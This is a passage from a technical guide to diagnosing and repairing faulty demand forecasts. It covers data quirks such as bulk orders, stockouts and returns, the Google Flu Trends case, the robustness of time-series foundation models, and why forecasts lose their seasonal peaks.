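| Fast sellers | Filled in with TimesNet | 23.03% | +0.87% |
| Slow sellers | Recorded sales | 37.04% | −1.72% |
| Slow sellers | Filled in with TimesNet | 37.33% | +7.78% |

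Filling in demand clearly helped for fast sellers. For slow sellers, TimesNet replaced a small underestimate with a larger overestimate, probably because occasional sales give little evidence of how many sales were lost while an item was out of stock.

A 7% bias is also very different from a collapse to 6 units. Stockouts of a few hours lower a forecast too gradually for a plausibility check to detect. The danger is that the error sustains itself, as it would if the company ordered according to Forecast B. With sales of 6, the formula would move the level only from 6.25 to about 6.1. Wang and colleagues describe the same cycle, in which low forecasts lead to further stockouts, which lower the next forecasts.

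### Other quirks in the records

Other recording faults affect the forecast through the same formula. The examples in the table use the spare part, with α = 0.5 and a level of 100 before the fault. The rows about last year's peak and the promotion assume software that also accounts for seasonality and promotions.

| Quirk | What the records contain | Forecast | Sound forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off peak a year ago | 100 and 500 in the same week of two years | 300 for that week | 100 |
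| Failed data feed | Two weeks of missing sales stored as zeros | 25 | 100 |
| Duplicated records | One week's sales entered twice, as 200 | 150 | 100 |
| Return booked as a negative sale | 500 one week, −300 the next | 0 | 100 |
| Changed units | Four weeks counted in boxes of ten, so 10 a week | 16 | 10 boxes |
| Wrong promotion date | Correct sales, but a promotion entered one week late | 100, then 143 | 143, then 100 |

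The one-off peak is dangerous because it can reappear in the forecast after people have forgotten it. A program that estimates seasonality by averaging the same week of past years gets 300, and with only two years of data it is unlikely to recognise the 500 as an exception. Valtitude's *SAP IBP Worst Practices WP3*, a blog post by a consulting firm, describes a live planning system that forecast large spikes every January for a product with no demand for more than 18 months. The firm blames a regression that mistook old spikes for seasonality and the lack of a marker showing that the product was dormant. This is a single anecdote from a company that sells the remedy, but it shows that such a forecast can get through a working system.

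Correcting for a return can make the forecast worse. Suppose the customer sends back 400 of the 500 units a week later, while other customers buy the usual 100. If the system subtracts returns from sales, it records −300, and the level drops from 300 to 0. *Phorecaster365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) proposes a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting that keeps returns apart from gross sales and checks for duplicate entries, missing feeds and wrong unit conversions before forecasting. The design is a useful list of precautions, but Kazemzadeh and Naderi have used only synthetic data and do not claim that it improves accuracy.

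A forecast is hard to call right or wrong when the units in its data change, for example from single parts to boxes. After enough weeks of data in boxes, a forecast of 10 is the correct number of boxes. It is a collapse only if the purchasing program reads it as 10 single parts.

When the promotion date is wrong, all the past sales are correct but an input about the future is not. The 143 in the table comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that a typical promotion multiplied sales by 1.43. Entering the date a week late causes a shortage during the promotion and a surplus afterwards. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend storing each promotion plan's dates and when the plan became known, so that anyone investigating the forecast later can see which plan the software used.

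### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of a forecasting system that went wrong because of its inputs. It used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google built it to predict the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which typically arrive two weeks late.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) explains that the developers of Google Flu Trends looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms fit well only because they also peak in winter, and the paper calls this first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". The developers removed searches about high school basketball, but they could remove only the terms they recognised as irrelevant. When a new flu virus, H1N1, spread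 outside the usual season in 2009, the system missed it completely.

After Google revised it in 2009, the system later erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Its estimates for the 2011–12 season were more than 50% too high, and the following winter it reported more than twice the CDC's figure.

Lazer and colleagues think the most likely cause is that Google had changed its own search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it now suggested additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it now showed possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. The same search count could then correspond to a different amount of flu, just as the same sales figure represents a different quantity after a company switches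 from counting single parts to counting boxes.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 search terms it used, so nobody outside the company could test them, but searches for flu treatments closely followed the system's errors. The rival explanation, that news coverage frightened people into searching, cannot easily account for two years of overestimates.

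Comparing Google Flu Trends with a simple benchmark would have exposed the problem. A model that used only the delayed CDC figures and the usual yearly pattern had an average error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. A model that combined Google Flu Trends with the CDC figures had an error of 0.232, so the searches contained useful information.

### How current models respond to bad inputs

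Unlike exponential smoothing, newer forecasting models are too complex to work through by hand, so researchers damage the input on purpose and compare the forecasts before and after. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models this way on electricity and weather data. Each model made one forecast from the true history and one from a history with an artificial fault, and both were scored against the same outcome.

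The faults fall into four classes. A failure is catastrophic if the squared error rose at least tenfold, which makes the typical error about three times as large.

| Fault class | What happens to the history | Median rise in squared error | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | A brief spike, burst or shift in one series, displaced in time | 3.7% | 0 |
| Dependency fracture | Related series react to the same event with the wrong timing, strength or direction | 0.1% | 0 |
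| Regime change with missing data | Trend, season and volatility all change, and blocks of data disappear around the change | About 18,000% | 537 |
| Cascading sensor failure | One sensor's error spreads to other series, which then lose data too | About 1,400% | 347 |

All 884 catastrophic failures came from regime changes and cascading failures. They occurred in 86% of the 625 combinations of model, dataset and severity for regime changes, and in 56% of the 625 for cascading failures.

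This supports the view that bad data can cause absurd forecasts, because the same models did well with the undamaged histories. Brief spikes seemed to do little harm, but they usually left the last observation unchanged. We can infer this because, in the median case, they did not affect the benchmark's simplest method, a naive forecast that repeats the last value. The result fits Ledolter's finding that an outlier far from the forecast origin does little damage. It does not test the case that worries planners most, a spike in the last observation, like the bulk order in Forecast A.

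The regime changes resemble a lasting unit error more than a single odd sale. They moved the end of the history so far from the truth that the naive forecast failed as well. The test also assumes the change was false, because the outcome always continued the undamaged series. If a similar change in sales were real, a model that followed it would be right.

A fault's effect on the forecast also depends on the model. In the regime-change class, the median squared error rose by 9% for LSTM, an older type of neural network, and by about 87,000% for TimesFM. The three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the largest average increases across all faults, although TimesFM had the second-lowest error on clean data. LSTM may be stable because it reacts little to recent values, which helps when those values are false but would make it slow to follow a real change. Because Zhao and colleagues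 created every fault themselves, their results cannot be used to estimate what share of bad forecasts in ordinary use comes from bad data.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the newer Chronos-2. On the datasets where it forecast a single series, Chronos-2 did no better than repeating the last value, and sometimes did worse, when the input contained sensor faults.

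In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) added outliers to the history of a smooth wave and compared Chronos with Chronos-Bolt, a related model of comparable size trained on similar data. In one set of trials they kept the number of outliers fixed and made them larger, and in another they increased the number of outliers.

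The main difference was in how the models represent numbers. Chronos sorts values into bins and treats each bin like a word, which limits how extreme an outlier can appear. Chronos-Bolt keeps the size of each value, so a very large outlier dominates the rest of the history, and Chronos-Bolt's forecasts got steadily worse as the outliers grew. With few or moderate outliers, Chronos was more accurate. But its results varied more from trial to trial, because it sometimes forecast an outlier of its own, as if the odd values were part of the pattern. A bulk order from months ago could therefore cause a sudden swing in such a model's forecast, which would not happen with exponential smoothing. The models' loss functions and the length of the stretches they process at once also affected the results.

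### A collapse from clean data

Google released TimesFM-3 in August 2026. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested it on simulated series, which the model cannot have seen in training. Scattered outliers did not reduce its accuracy much, and on two seasonal processes they improved its accuracy relative to an automatic ARIMA program, by 14% and 10%.

A series with no outliers and only a little noise caused a much stranger failure. It grew along an S-shaped curve and had flattened out near a value of 200 by the end of its 200 observations. The researchers asked for forecasts of the next 48 steps, during which the actual series stayed at that level.

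| Method | Forecast at step 48 | Average scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 128 | 8.37 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 98 | 12.22 |
| Chronos-2 | 146 | 5.30 |
| Automatic ARIMA | Not reported | 2.51 |
| Naive, repeating the last value | Not reported | 1.11 |

The forecasts in the table are averages over 200 simulated series, so the decline was not a rare accident. Three foundation models from two different developers all produced it. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish the cause, because nobody can explain the behavior of TimesFM-3 by reading its 330 million parameters. At the 12-step horizon of their main test, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method. Ebrahim and colleagues advise users to compare long-horizon forecasts from such models with the recent level before relying on them.

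On 101 US economic series, TimesFM-3 was about as accurate as the classical methods overall, but in a few cases it extended a recent movement much too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. The resulting forecasts resemble the 460 units that a trend term produces from one bulk order, except that these records were correct and need no fixing.

These results show that searching for data quirks has limits. When a forecast swings suddenly, it still makes sense to suspect a quirk first, because quirks are common in business records and easy to test for. If the records are clean, the investigation has to move on to the model.

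### Finding the cause

The first step is to compare the new forecast with the previous forecast for the same week and with a seasonal naive forecast, which here is last year's sales in that week. For example, if last week's forecast for the first week of March was 100 and the new one is 300, the cause is probably something that changed between the two, perhaps a new sales record, a revised promotion plan or a software update. If last week's forecast was already 300, the cause is older or lies in the model. If last year's sales in that week were 500, the model may be treating a one-off peak as seasonal, so a forecast can agree with last year's sales and still be wrong.

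Next, someone should look at the recent records in as much detail as the company keeps. Individual orders show whether a weekly total of 500 came from one customer or fifty, and they also reveal duplicates and returns. This detail matters for stockouts in particular. Wang and colleagues note that a one-day stockout typically lowers weekly sales by only about 10%, too little to recognise in a weekly total.

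The investigator needs the data as they were when the software made the forecast. If a clerk has since corrected a duplicated entry, the current records won't explain the 150. Kazemzadeh and Naderi's design keeps a copy of the inputs for every forecast and stores both when an event happened and when the system learned of it. The investigator should first rerun the forecast on this copy without changing anything. If the odd number doesn't reappear, the company may have run the software or transferred the result incorrectly.

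The third step is to correct the suspect record and forecast again with everything else unchanged. If replacing 500 with 100 brings the forecast from 300 back to 100, the bulk order explains the whole jump. If the forecast falls only to 200, something else also contributes. Zhao and colleagues made the same paired comparison in reverse.

If the method estimates its settings from the history, the investigator can do this twice, first with the old settings and then with newly estimated ones. Any improvement in the first run comes from removing the outlier's direct effect. Further improvement in the second suggests that the outlier had also distorted the settings, which is the indirect effect Ledolter describes.

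A successful correction shows which record caused the forecast, but it doesn't show that the record was wrong, so someone still has to ask the customer whether to expect more orders like it.

If the records look sound, the investigator can then vary the other inputs one at a time. Moving a promotion by a week, removing it or restoring last month's price shows how much each input contributes. If an input that should matter changes nothing, the software may not be reading it. If no input explains the swing, the investigator can try another forecasting method on the same data. In the plateau simulation, no record or input would have explained the decline, but a forecast that repeated the last value would have shown at once that something was wrong.

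### Repairing the forecast

The best repair depends on what the investigation found. The table compares three repairs for the week after the bulk order and the week after the stockout, again with α at 0.5 and no trend.

| Repair | After the bulk order | After the stockout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 6 |
| Correct the bulk order, or mark the stockout weeks as missing | 100 | 100 |
| Use last year's sales as a fallback | About 100 | About 100 |
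| Keep the forecast between 50 and 150 | 150 | 50 |

Correcting the data is the most thorough repair, because it also fixes later forecasts and keeps the quirk out of the baseline used for plausibility checks. The company should keep the original entry too, in case the order turns out to be real. Its planners can also forecast the usual demand from the corrected history and handle the large customer separately.

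There is no correct sales figure for weeks when a product is out of stock, so it is better to mark them as missing. Exponential smoothing can then skip them and leave the level at 100. This assumes demand stayed the same while the shelf was empty, which becomes less certain the longer the gap lasts. A more ambitious option is to estimate the lost sales, but this did more harm than good for slow sellers in the Dingdong data.

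Many foundation models accept missing values directly. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces such a model, measured how missing values affect forecasts by hiding between 10% and 75% of the history. In all three models tested, scattered gaps unexpectedly did more damage than continuous blocks of the same total length. The researchers attribute this to scattered gaps affecting every stretch of data the model reads, while blocks leave most stretches intact. Marking one continuous stockout as missing should therefore be relatively safe, although the test did not separately examine gaps right before the forecast origin.

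Damping the trend helps only if a trend is part of the problem. It shrinks the trend by a fixed factor for each week ahead. With a factor of 0.8, the forecast for four weeks after the bulk order falls from 460 to about 394, and no later forecast can exceed 460. This prevents the absurd forecast of 2,380 for next year. But the level is still 300, so damping doesn't correct the jump itself or Forecast B.

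A fallback forecast is useful when an order is due before anyone has found the cause. Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose that the system withhold a faulty forecast or replace it with a fallback the company has approved in advance, and record that it did so. Last year's sales are a reasonable fallback for a seasonal product, but a year after the bulk order they would give a forecast of 500.

Capping the output is the easiest repair to automate, but it does the least to remove the cause. If the company limits forecasts to 150, the software still holds a level of 300. With ordinary sales, the uncapped forecasts for the following weeks would be 200, 150 and 125, so the capped forecast stays at 150 for three weeks before it starts to fall. The cap reduces the total excess from 400 units to 200. Because 150 is normal for a busy season, a planner has no reason to question it. The cap would also hold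 the forecast at 150 if demand really had tripled.

A lower limit can be just as misleading. After the stockout, the version with a trend forecasts −19 units, an obvious error. If the software replaces negative values with zero, the planner sees a forecast that suggests nobody wants the product any more. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend using such a limit only where negative values are impossible, since net sales can fall below zero when customers return goods. A company that limits its forecasts should also store the original values and flag every forecast that the limit changed.

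## Why forecasts lose their seasonal pattern

Forecast C predicts 100 units for every week of the year, although sales of the part rise to 130 in the busy season and fall to 70 in the quiet one. An investigator who follows the steps in the previous section may find no bulk order, stockout or other data quirk to correct. More often, the model causes the flattening. But a flat forecast is sometimes the best one available, so the investigator also has to check whether sales had a predictable seasonal pattern.

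### Averaging over possible peaks

Many models learn by minimising squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Suppose sales in a certain week will be either 130 or 70, with equal probability. The expected squared error of a forecast f is

½(130 − f)² + ½(70 − f)² = 900 + (f − 100)²,

which is smallest when f is 100, a value that will not occur. In general, the best forecast under squared error is the average of the possible futures. If a model cannot tell whether the busy season will come in summer or in winter, the high and low outcomes cancel in every week, and the average is Forecast C.

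Usually the timing is less uncertain than that, and averaging shrinks the season without removing it. Write the part's sales as 100 + 30 cos(θ), where θ runs through 2π radians in a year. Suppose the peak comes early or late by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of s radians. The average over all possible timings is

100 + 30 exp(−s²/2) cos(θ).

The averaged curve still peaks in the expected week, but its amplitude shrinks by a factor of exp(−s²/2), where s is in radians. One radian is 52/(2π) weeks, or about eight weeks.

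| Standard deviation of the timing error | In radians | Amplitude of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.24 | 29 units |
| 4 weeks | 0.48 | 27 units |
| 8.3 weeks | 1.00 | 18 units |
| 12 weeks | 1.45 | 10 units |
| 16 weeks | 1.93 | 5 units |

A yearly pattern therefore keeps almost all of its amplitude when its timing is uncertain by a few weeks. Shorter cycles are much more sensitive. For a weekly pattern in daily data, one radian is only 1.1 days, so a timing error of one day removes a third of the amplitude.

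When s is one radian, a forecast with the full swing of 30 units has a mean squared error of 354 over the year, ignoring noise. The damped forecast has an error of 284, and the flat forecast has an error of 450. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model towards the damped curve. If the timing error exceeds about ten weeks, the flat forecast has a lower error than the full-swing forecast.

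How much a forecast flattens a peak depends on how well the model can predict the peak, which may differ from how much the peak moves. Easter moves by up to five weeks, but its date is known years ahead. A model that receives the calendar doesn't need to average over possible dates. Without the calendar, the model has to treat the date as uncertain and will flatten the Easter peak, producing the same smooth curve as real uncertainty would.

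### Means, medians and modes

Other training losses lead to other compromises. Yu and colleagues compared three foundation models on a series that jumped between 0 and 1. TimesFM is trained on squared error, which favours the mean. Chronos-Bolt is trained on a quantile loss, which favours the median for its central forecast. Chronos is trained to predict which bin a value falls into, and its forecast can be the single most likely value, the mode.

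TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos gave similar forecasts when the series alternated regularly between 0 and 1. When each step was random, TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt forecast values between 0 and 1, while Chronos stayed close to either 0 or 1. As Yu and colleagues mixed more randomness into the regular pattern, the TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt forecasts moved further towards the middle. Chronos's forecasts are not necessarily better, because on the random series a forecast of 0 or 1 has twice the expected squared error of a forecast of 0.5.

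For the spare part, a median forecast would keep more of the seasonal pattern than a mean forecast. With a timing error of one radian, the median for the expected peak week is about 123 units, while the mean is 118. But for items that sell rarely, a median forecast can remove the pattern altogether. Suppose a part sells one unit in 40% of weeks during the busy season and in 20% of weeks otherwise. Average demand doubles in the busy season, but the median is zero all year.

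Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 on simulated items that sold nothing in about 70% of periods, though these items had no seasonal pattern. The model's point forecast was close to zero because it is a median. Its average absolute error was lower than that of the classical methods, but forecasting zero for every period gave an even lower error, and either forecast would cause persistent stockouts. TimesFM-3 also reports nine quantiles, and averaging them nearly eliminated the downward bias. A company that stocks slow sellers should therefore base its orders on the mean or a high quantile, even if the median is more accurate by this measure.

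### Seasonal terms that the software drops

Classical forecasting programs can lose the seasonal pattern by choosing a model with no seasonal term. AutoETS fits many versions of exponential smoothing, some with a seasonal term and some without, and keeps the one with the best score. AutoARIMA does the same with ARIMA models. Ebrahim and colleagues tested both programs on monthly series from two simulated seasonal processes, with 200 series for each combination of process and series length, and set the seasonal period to 12 months.

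| History | AutoETS chose a seasonal model | AutoARIMA chose a seasonal model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 8.5% and 0% of series | 0% and 0% |
| 48 months | 98% and 100% | 100% and 100% |

One of the two processes was a form of exponential smoothing, so AutoETS had the right model among its candidates. With 24 months of data, AutoETS still had a scaled error of 3.03 on that process, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. A second implementation of the classical programs, in R, failed in the same way.

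The scoring rule explains why AutoETS is so reluctant. The rule, called AICc, rewards a close fit and adds a penalty of

2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

for a model with k estimated quantities and n observations. Simple exponential smoothing has a k of 3. Adding a monthly pattern of constant size raises k to 15, mostly because the pattern needs a starting value for each month. With 24 observations, the penalty is 7 for the simple model and 90 for the seasonal one, so the seasonal model wins only if it reduces the sum of squared errors more than 31-fold. With 48 observations, the penalties are 7 and 45, and a reduction by a factor of 2.2 is enough.

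Two years of data give only two observations for each month, and two high Julys may be a coincidence, so there is reason not to assume a seasonal pattern. But a planner who knows that the part is for a lawnmower has evidence of seasonality that the formula does not use.

A forecast that goes flat in this way may also have the wrong level. If the history ends in the busiest weeks, the estimated level could be close to 130, and the company would order about 1,560 units too many over the following year. Averaging over uncertain peaks would leave the forecast near 100, so the level of a flat forecast is a clue to why it went flat.

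More history doesn't always solve the problem. With 96 months of data from one of the processes, the Python version of AutoETS had an error of 2.41, compared with 1.04 for the R version. The Python version had set the weight for updating the seasonal pattern close to zero, so its forecasts kept an old pattern while the real one drifted.

Some programs test for seasonality before fitting a model. The test that Ebrahim and colleagues tried needs at least three cycles, so at 24 months it treated every series as non-seasonal. Without a seasonal period, even the seasonal naive forecast repeated the last value, which raised its error on one process from 1.09 to 4.26. A company should enter the cycle length manually for items that it knows to be seasonal, but not for every short series. On 1,000 real monthly series cut to their last 24 observations, repeating last year's values had an error of 1.31,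 compared with 1.18 for AutoARIMA and 1.05 for TimesFM-3.

When a new part has less than one full cycle of history, the planner has to take the seasonal pattern from another source, such as the older part it replaces.

### Fast cycles inside a patch

Many foundation models cut a series into patches and turn each patch into one list of numbers before they model patterns in the series. Chronos-Bolt uses patches of 16 values and TimesFM-3 uses patches of 32. In daily sales data, a 16-value patch covers more than two weeks, so each weekly peak lies inside a patch and the model has to recover it from that list.

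Yu and colleagues compared Chronos-Bolt models with patch sizes of 1 and 16 on a signal that combined a slow wave with a fast one. The model with the larger patches did much worse on the fast wave. Mathematical analysis and measurements inside the model suggest this happens because the model holds slow and fast movements in almost separate parts of its internal representation, and its attention, which sets how much weight each part of the history gets, responds mainly to the slow ones. Yu and colleagues think training encourages this because slow movements usually contain the main structure of a series, while fast ones are often noise.

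Patches can also be misaligned with the cycle. If one 16-day patch starts on a Monday, the next starts on a Wednesday, so a Saturday peak falls at a different position in each. Yu and colleagues found that such mismatches distort the cycle in the model's input.

When a series combined a large pattern with a small one, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai reproduced the small pattern less well as the difference in size grew. Chronos kept more of it because sorting values into bins makes nearby numbers look more distinct. For example, a forecast for a shop whose sales double every summer might have a good yearly curve but hardly any weekend peaks.

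Large patches also help with outliers. When Yu and colleagues added many outliers to a wave, the model with patches of 16 filtered them out better than the one with patches of 1. It is hard to build a model that smooths away odd spikes but keeps every sharp weekly peak. A model can also sometimes forecast a cycle that fits inside a single patch. In the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, 24 months of data did not fill one TimesFM-3 patch, yet the model nearly matched the seasonal naive forecast on one of the two seasonal processes.

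### Simple patterns as a test

If foundation models flatten seasons in general, they should do so even on patterns that anyone could continue by eye. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleTimeBench, a test built from 28 kinds of simple series, including straight lines, regular waves, waves that change over time and pure noise. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto each received 208 values and forecast the next 48.

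Two of the measures concern damping. The first is the share of forecast points that err towards the historical mean, which should be about half. The second is the average step-to-step change in the outcome divided by the average step-to-step change in the forecast, so a value of 2 means that the forecast moves half as much as the outcome.

| Average over trends and waves | Ideal | Chronos-2 | Moirai | Toto |
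|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors towards the mean | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Movement of outcome / movement of forecast | 1 | 1.90 | 2.20 | 1.88 |

The averages for all three models make the problem seem more general than it is. The first measure counts only the direction of errors, not their size. On straight lines, 98% of Chronos-2's errors were towards the mean, but they were only about 1% as large as the errors of a forecast that repeated the historical mean. Damping also varied greatly between kinds of series, as the next table shows for Chronos-2. The table adds a third measure, which compares how far outcomes and forecasts lie from the historical mean and is roughly the inverse of the amplitude ratio R.

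| Series | Distance from mean, outcome / forecast | Movement, outcome / forecast | Error relative to forecasting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular sawtooth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Wave that dies away | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| Exponential growth | 1.31 | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| Wave with a changing pace | 1.97 | 2.83 | 1.06 |

Chronos-2 reproduced the regular pattern almost perfectly. When the length of the cycle changed, its forecast had about half the correct swing and was slightly less accurate than a flat line. This is consistent with the averaging argument if the model could not determine when the next peak would come. The series followed an exact formula, however, so the uncertainty came from the model rather than the data. The language models in the Forecast Critic experiments also had trouble with changes in cycle length.

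Ghoroghchian and colleagues then fine-tuned Chronos-2, giving it extra training to see which faults this could repair. Training on exponential growth alone improved the measures of error and damping on such series by more than 50%. The architecture could therefore forecast rapid growth, but the original training had not prepared the model for it. Training on all 28 kinds of series at once helped much less, reducing the typical percentage error by about 5%. They suspect that the architecture cannot learn so many patterns together, though they accept that longer or different training might help. None of the experiments trained the model only on the wave with a changing pace.

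A model could also avoid averaging if another series showed in advance when the peak would come, as orders for new machines might for spare parts. All three models made poor use of such series. On a stretch of the Delaware River, where high water reaches the lower gauge about 14 hours after the upper one, adding the upper gauge reduced Chronos-2's error by 6% and that of DLinear, a model with only 840 parameters, by 24%. Chronos-2 did use inputs when it was given their future values, so a planner should enter a known season or event as a future input wherever the software allows it. But when Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year this way, its error rose in seven of eight tests.

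### Changing one property at a time

In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) looked for the point at which a pattern disappears. They generated series from a formula and changed one setting, such as cycle length, while keeping the random noise identical, so any difference between two forecasts had to come from that setting. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 each received 200 values and forecast the next 200, with 50 draws of noise for every setting.

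Both models kept the right wavelength for regular waves at every setting from 5 to 100 steps, although the longest wave completed only two cycles in the history. AutoETS dropped the season when it had the same number of cycles, but the noise here was only a twentieth of the amplitude. Jander and colleagues measured the wavelength but not the amplitude, so their main result would not reveal a forecast with half the proper amplitude. Their plots show that the models reduced the amplitude at some wavelengths.

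The models did worse on a zigzag that rose steadily for a fixed number of steps, fell for the same number, and repeated. Jander and colleagues call each change of direction a regime switch. TimesFM-2.5 lost the pattern when each rise or fall lasted 25 steps or more, and Chronos-2 lost it at 50 or more. These are real failures, because the zigzag had almost no noise and its next turn was predictable.

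The number of visible cycles does not fully explain the breakdown. With turns every 25 steps, the history contained four complete cycles, and TimesFM-2.5 forecast a smooth wave of the same length well. Jander and colleagues suggest that training data may be responsible. Eleven of the 23 datasets used to train Chronos-2 concern energy or transport, which tend to have smooth daily and weekly cycles, and most of the TimesFM datasets are also periodic. But they did not retrain either model, so the architecture may also contribute. The risk for a planner is that a model can forecast one product's season very well and miss another's because the peak has a different shape.

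### When a flat forecast is right

In another test, Jander and colleagues used an autoregressive series, in which each value's deviation from the average is a fixed share of the previous deviation plus random noise. Both models forecast nearly flat lines unless the share was as high as 0.98. Jander and colleagues advise against using either model for such series.

That advice is too harsh, because a nearly flat line is the right point forecast here. Suppose the spare part's sales average 100 a week with no seasonal pattern, and 60% of any deviation from that average carries over to the next week. After a week with sales of 120, the best forecasts for the next three weeks are 112, 107 and 104, and later forecasts stay close to 100. Actual sales will be much more jagged because of noise that nobody can predict. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-2.5 was among the best methods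 on this family of processes.

For pure noise, the best forecast is flat, and Ghoroghchian and colleagues count it as the correct answer in their test. On normally distributed noise, Chronos-2 was as accurate as the historical mean, and its error was 29% smaller than the error from repeating the last value. This gap matches theory, because a forecast that repeats an old value has that value's noise as well as the noise in the outcome, so its typical error is √2 times as large as the mean's.

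### Telling the cases apart

The planner should first check whether the pattern was stable in past cycles by fitting a smooth yearly curve to each year separately and noting when it peaks. If the peaks came in weeks 25, 26 and 27, their standard deviation is one week, and the averaging formula would reduce the amplitude by less than 1%, so uncertain timing would not explain a flat forecast for that part. If they came in weeks 14, 30 and 41, the standard deviation is almost 14 weeks, and the best average forecast would have a swing of only about 8 units. Three years give a rough estimate at best, and the planner should first account for any peak that moved for a known reason, such as Easter or a promotion.

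Next, the planner can forecast past years with a flat line and with the seasonal naive forecast, and compare the errors. The table shows the expected squared errors if the average stays at 100 and any seasonal pattern repeats exactly.

| Season and noise | Flat at 100 | Last year's sales | Average of the last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing of 30, noise with a standard deviation of 15 | 675 | 450 | 300 |
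| Swing of 30, noise with a standard deviation of 25 | 1,075 | 1,250 | 833 |
| No season, noise with a standard deviation of 15 | 225 | 450 | 300 |

If the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last year's sales, is consistently more accurate than the flat forecast, as in the first row, the model has missed a useful seasonal pattern. If it is less accurate, that is weaker evidence that the flat forecast is right, because noise in last year's sales can hide a real pattern. This happens in the second row, where the seasonality is just as real and averaging three years of sales reveals it. Someone who tried only the seasonal naive forecast would wrongly conclude that the flat forecast was right.

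The prediction intervals can also help explain a flat forecast. If the interval rises in the busy season while the point forecast stays flat, the model has detected the seasonal pattern but the point forecast doesn't show it, as with the slow seller whose median is always zero. The company can then use the mean or an upper quantile instead. If the interval stays the same width and height all year, the model either found no seasonal pattern or could not predict its timing.

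An interval of constant width can look well calibrated on average. Without noise, a range from 71.5 to 128.5 would contain the part's sales in 80% of weeks, as an 80% interval should, but it would miss about five weeks around each peak and five around each low point. The planner should therefore count misses by season. Ebrahim and colleagues report a similar effect across different kinds of series. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 80% to 83% of outcomes on average at every history length, but 58% to 92% in individual scenarios.

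### Smoothed storms in AI weather forecasts

AI weather models weaken storms in much the same way that demand models flatten peaks. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's global AI weather model. If a model predicts a storm of the right strength in the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, once for the missing storm and once for the false one, so predicting a weak, blurred storm gives a lower error.

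Subich and colleagues show that if a model can only partly predict a quantity, squared error is lowest when the ratio of the forecast's spread to the real spread equals the correlation between forecast and outcome. For the spare part with a timing error of one radian, the correlation is 0.61, which again gives a forecast swing of 18 units.

They changed the loss function so that uncertainty about position no longer rewards a smaller swing. For a single wave with a true amplitude A, a forecast amplitude a and a correlation c, the mean squared error is

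½(a − A)² + aA(1 − c).

The second part of the loss shrinks as a gets smaller, so damping can lower the loss. The adjusted loss replaces aA in that part with the larger of a² and A², so reducing a below A no longer lowers the loss. The table shows both losses for the spare part.

| Forecast swing | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 450 | 804 |
| 18 units | 284 | 424 |
| 30 units | 354 | 354 |

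Subich and colleagues apply the adjustment in GraphCast separately to weather patterns of each size, from continental systems to local storms. Otherwise the model could compensate for missing small storms by exaggerating large ones.

The fine-tuning took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor. It reduced the scale below which GraphCast's five-day forecasts were noticeably too smooth from about 1,250 km to about 160 km. The original model made tropical cyclones too weak, increasingly so at longer horizons. The fine-tuned version largely corrected this and placed the storms no less accurately. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, both versions came within about 125 km of the right position five days ahead, but the original forecast a much weaker storm. However, the fine-tuned version's longer forecasts contain slightly too much fine detail.

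The adjusted loss may not improve every demand forecast as much as it improves weather forecasts. Subich and colleagues chose it for weather because the amount of variation at each scale stays fairly stable, and they expect it to help mainly in related fields such as turbulence. Errors in timing also matter more in demand planning. A hurricane warning needs the storm's true strength even if the position is slightly off, but a planner who orders a full-sized season for the wrong eight weeks ends up with both a shortage and a surplus. If the timing is uncertain, a range for each week, or several complete forecasts with the peak at different dates, would help the planner more than one sharp curve.
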